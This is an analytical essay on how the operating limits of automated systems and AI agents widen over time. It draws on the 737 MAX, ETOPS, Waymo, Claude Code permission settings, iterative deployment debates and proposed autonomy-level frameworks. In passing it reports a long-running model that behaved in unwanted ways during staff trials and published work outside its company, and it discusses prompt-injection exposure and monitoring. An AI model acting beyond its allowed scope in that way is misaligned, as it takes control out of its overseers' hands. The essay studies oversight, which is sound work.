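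These cases are included because good records of them exist, so they are not a random sample. Accident investigators documented the 737 MAX, and government investigations revealed much of what the public knows about Tesla's crashes. Anthropic itself published most of the evidence on automatic approval. Investigations over-represent failures, while company reports probably over-represent changes that went well enough to publish. A hospital that lets its scanning software do one more task without trouble may leave no public record.

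The table therefore can't show what share of expansions go wrong. It is more useful for testing explanations, because an explanation that fails in a well-documented case can't account for every expansion. The "main pressure" column is also partly a judgement, because several pressures usually acted together and companies rarely publish their full reasons.

### Why the limits widened

Cost and competition fit more of the cases than any other explanation. Airlines wanted direct ocean routes, and Betterment and Schwab each moved into the other's market. But the same pressures can narrow a service. Schwab closed its hybrid robo-adviser, and JPMorgan closed its robo-adviser. Companies also don't always expand as soon as regulators allow it. Waymo waited about 20 months after California approved freeway rides before offering them to the public.

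The clearest comparison is between ETOPS and MCAS, which developed in the same industry, under the same regulator and with strong commercial interests behind both. The FAA set maximum engine shutdown rates for ETOPS, but its key certification engineers did not know how much Boeing had expanded MCAS. Competition explains why companies seek a wider scope much better than it explains what evidence they must provide first.

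Users widened the scope themselves where they controlled the limit. Tesla drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, doctors could use products off-label, and Claude Code users could tell it to stop asking for permission. Airlines and Waymo passengers couldn't change their limits, which held until a company or regulator changed them. Building a limit into the product isn't enough if users can loosen it. Claude Code enforced its limit, but most of its users had loosened it at some point.

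Uneventful use can build enough trust to widen a limit. ETOPS formalized this by requiring an airline to have a year of experience under the 120-minute limit before it could fly under the 180-minute one. Claude Code users also approved more actions automatically as they gained experience. Anthropic saw this as a sign of steadily growing trust, but noted that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit them. Other expansions came too soon to be explained this way. OpenAI gave Codex optional internet access after 18 days, and Boeing expanded MCAS before the aircraft had carried any airline passengers.

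Better technology helped too, most clearly when engines became more reliable. But when Anthropic's models became much better at finding software flaws, the company tightened the limits on who could use them. Greater capability can make a system both more useful and more dangerous, so it doesn't reliably lead to a wider scope.

Even for coding agents, capability explains only part of the change. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That suggests people were supervising less because the agent was doing better. But across all users, the longest runs lengthened steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang".

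The overhang is hard to establish. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest runs in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic points out, the five hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate may also be good enough for a draft that someone will test, but it doesn't justify letting the model run unchecked commands on a live database.

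Wider access can benefit the public, and the evidence for this is strongest in eye screening. Early access to Mythos Preview also helped defenders find thousands of software flaws. But Utah expanded AI prescribing to new companies before it had published robust evidence that patients benefited. The slow uptake of AI eye tests also showed that benefit does not guarantee wide use. Public benefit is a good reason to allow an expansion, but it seems to drive expansion less than convenience or revenue does.

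### Function creep and the 737 MAX

Three theories describe how a limit can weaken without anyone openly deciding to abandon it. In *The concept of function creep*, the Dutch legal scholar Koops (2021) studied the term "function creep", which critics of surveillance often use without defining. In a typical example, a city installs cameras to collect road tolls, and the police later use them to look for suspects.

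Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what people understand the system to be for. According to a summary in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative, so the discussion it calls for does not take place. Scope creep as defined here is slightly different because it depends on the lack of a new safety decision based on evidence.

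MCAS fits Koops's definition well. Raising the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser and dropping one condition for its activation could each pass for an engineering adjustment. Together, these changes turned a function for rare manoeuvres into one that a single faulty sensor could trigger soon after take-off. The old description remained in use, so the officials who approved the pilots' manual had little reason to discuss MCAS as something new.

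Records showing that those officials had known about the change and debated it as a new function would count against this account. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff did know, so "imperceptible" is too strong for the agency as a whole, but not everyone who needed to judge the change knew about it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute objects to treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing. The objection is especially strong for general-purpose AI models, because it is hard to say what the "proper activity" of a model such as Claude would be, whereas MCAS had a narrow job to depart from.

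### The normalisation of deviance and Waymo's closed lanes

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed her theory from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. After each flight, engineers studied what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, at one point with heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

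Vaughan found that NASA had followed its own procedures, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard gradually moved. She called this the normalisation of deviance, which Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* summarises as behaviour that outsiders see as deviant becoming normal to insiders. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

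It was 36°F on the morning of the last launch. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers, and all seven crew members died.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes followed a similar cycle of incident, repair and return to service. In the spring of 2026, the company responded by restricting freeway driving. That autumn, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times, but it kept the service open until California's regulator intervened.

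This pattern is consistent with a shift in the standard but doesn't prove one, because Waymo's internal deliberations are not public. Minutes showing that the company set a fixed limit on lane entries before service began, and that the autumn incidents stayed within it, would be evidence against Vaughan's explanation. So would messages showing that managers thought the service unsafe and continued anyway, because that would be knowing misconduct, the explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA.

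The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the same theory to AI systems that are vulnerable to prompt injection. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) worried that nobody would take the danger seriously until an attack caused large and well-publicised losses. A company whose agents have been connected to the internet for a year without an attack may conclude that its precautions work, when nobody has yet seriously tried to attack them.

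### Rasmussen's safety boundary and coding agents

Vaughan's theory concerns how an organisation interprets warning signs, while *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why people keep moving towards danger. It describes work as bounded by three limits. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes intolerable if it crosses the second, and an accident may happen if it crosses the third, the safety boundary. Management pushes people away from bankruptcy and people push themselves away from excessive effort, and both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary.

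Backup protections can hide this movement because removing one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, and the person who removed it may not know that somebody else has weakened another. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had each made choices that saved money or time, and few could see how those choices combined.

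Claude Code users behaved much as this theory predicts. Each standing rule saved some clicks, and usually nothing bad followed, partly because tests, backups and old versions of files still offered protection. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which took extra effort, so least effort can't explain all of their behaviour.

Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 is a better test of whether users turn off checks to save effort. Automatic review removed most of the work of approving actions, so users had much less to gain from turning the checks off. If they still do so as often as before, saving effort was probably not their main reason.

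Rasmussen also warned that people tend to use up added safety margin, and cited research on drivers with anti-lock brakes. Something similar may be happening with automatic review, since customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unnoticed. The ETOPS shutdown rate shows airlines how close they are to the boundary, but a programmer with a broad standing rule has no comparable measure of how close an agent has come to deleting something important.

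### Can developers learn safety by deploying?

OpenAI is the best-known defender of "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems, learning from their use and improving the safeguards for the next ones. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI is advancing through a series of increasingly useful systems rather than in one leap. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

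Experience gives this argument some support. OpenAI reported, after its first two years of offering language models to outside developers, that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which staff tried out a model that could work unaided for very long periods and it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task instead of judging each action alone. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

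The pause was fairly easy because the model had no outside customers, but the limit did not contain every effect. In one incident, the model published its work outside the company, and other people used that work even though OpenAI quickly withdrew it.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend gradual deployment on different grounds. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They say a major reason is that developers struggle to anticipate every condition in which a more complex model might fail.

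Eye screening and ocean flights support this view, but AI trading agents do not, because Robinhood made them available to all its customers within four months. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a product's availability and its use, and many Robinhood customers were only experimenting at first. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect governments to regulate new high-risk uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse that led to new curbs on trading. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to it. Because the curbs came only after the crash, this argument holds better for the long run than for the first people harmed.

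Critics reply that a limited launch informs a company but also makes it harder to refuse the next expansion or reverse the last one, because customers, revenue and investors come to depend on the service. ETOPS shows this effect in a careful regulator, the FAA. Airlines feared losing routes they had invested in, and the FAA promised not to withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high engine shutdown rate.

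Supporters can point to rollbacks that happened despite the cost. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer, and Waymo stopped all freeway driving. These cases show that reversal is possible, but a government ordered or prompted each one. Waymo's earlier freeway restrictions were voluntary, and it lifted the second of them nine days after it began installing a fix. A company's promise to stop if necessary therefore weakens the critics' argument much less than an outside body's power to impose a rollback.

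A related dispute concerns the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI now attributes its caution in 2019 to a belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage says the caution had nothing to do with that belief, and that the staged release was already iterative deployment. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports Brundage's fear that OpenAI, in its new account, treats concerns as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A rare danger might not produce such evidence until after access has expanded. OpenAI responds that it also tests models before release and may limit the riskiest ones to trusted users or controlled settings.

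### Failures too rare for a pilot

Arithmetic favours the critics when an expansion is large. Suppose that a system fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that a pilot of 1,000 uses reveals the problem is only

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

If the developer then goes straight to a million uses, it should expect about 100 serious failures. Supporters of limited deployment would recommend smaller steps. With 10,000 uses in the next stage, there is about a 63% chance of at least one serious failure, and the developer can stop after one or two failures instead of 100.

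This solution works only if someone notices the failure, society can tolerate it, and the system changes little between stages. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. Trager doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

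Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, objected that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. Supporters can answer that holding a model back leaves its failures undiscovered, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests. But that experience came from monitored use by staff, so it supports an internal trial more directly than a public release.

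Some failures also arise only at scale. Rasmussen observed that communication technology was linking systems so closely that small, local experiments were becoming less informative, and mentioned computerised trading in the market turbulence of 1987. A thousand trading agents may do no harm on an exchange where a million similar agents would all sell at once, and separate trials with a thousand agents would not reveal that, however many were run.

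### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose dividing agents' autonomy into five levels, so that an increase becomes an explicit decision. The levels are based on the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs the work and asks the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. Feng and colleagues stress that a developer can choose the level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask before each action, and a simple arithmetic program can run unsupervised. They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI judged the expansions of their own coding agents.

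*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise treats the level as a measure of how much responsibility an organisation will accept. At the middle level, people can interrupt and reverse what the agent does. At the highest level, they set the policy in advance and the agent acts within it, which requires much stronger justification.

Levels alone don't define what an agent must show to move up. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for teams of coding agents, attaches evidence to each level.

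| What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suggest code | None |
| Edit files, with human approval | A correct record of its work |
| Edit without approval of each step | Every claim about the work verified or clearly flagged |
| Run other agents that build on each other's work | A traceable record of every hand-off |
| Merge and release software within a set policy | Signed records, independently checked results and a log that others can replay |

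The agent automatically loses a level if a measurement from new tests or real use crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. This addresses a gap in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which does not restart the count of reviewed prescriptions when the software changes.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most exact rule for promotion. Its system divides an agent's work on one skill into equal batches and measures the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent can move up only if that share is lower than it was three batches earlier and below a fixed threshold. If there is a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic.

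Weber and Taneja recognise that corrections can fall because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in every 100 outputs. A reviewer who catches 80% of them makes eight corrections. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only 20%, the number of corrections drops to two. With a threshold of 5%, the agent would then meet both correction requirements without having improved.

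They recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the tired reviewer catches only four of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 20%, and two corrections suggest roughly 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 real mistakes. The rule also could not promote an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. Their small pilot used an AI model to judge the quality of another AI system's answers, so it did not test whether the rule promotes the right agents.

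Different tasks need different evidence. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a team that lets an agent update outside software components on its own but requires a person to approve its plan for any change to the login system. The team revises these decisions with experience, such as three months of updates without an incident. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a rate of about one incident a month, which may be acceptable for minor updates but not for logins. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level, but leaves the numbers to the engineers.

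Thresholds may also not be binding. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) list safeguards that AI companies should have before agents automate most of their research. They define that point as when giving up the agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, competition would make it very hard to stop using the agents. Yet they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also warn that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

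A strict requirement can also prevent expansion because nobody has built a test for it. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes stages for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. To pass the first stage, an agent must succeed consistently on repeated attempts at a task and decline to answer when the images don't contain the answer. Nine of the twelve existing benchmarks don't test whether agents decline, and none reports both measures. As a result, no agent has formally passed even the first stage, and under the proposal agents would for now only assist human analysts.
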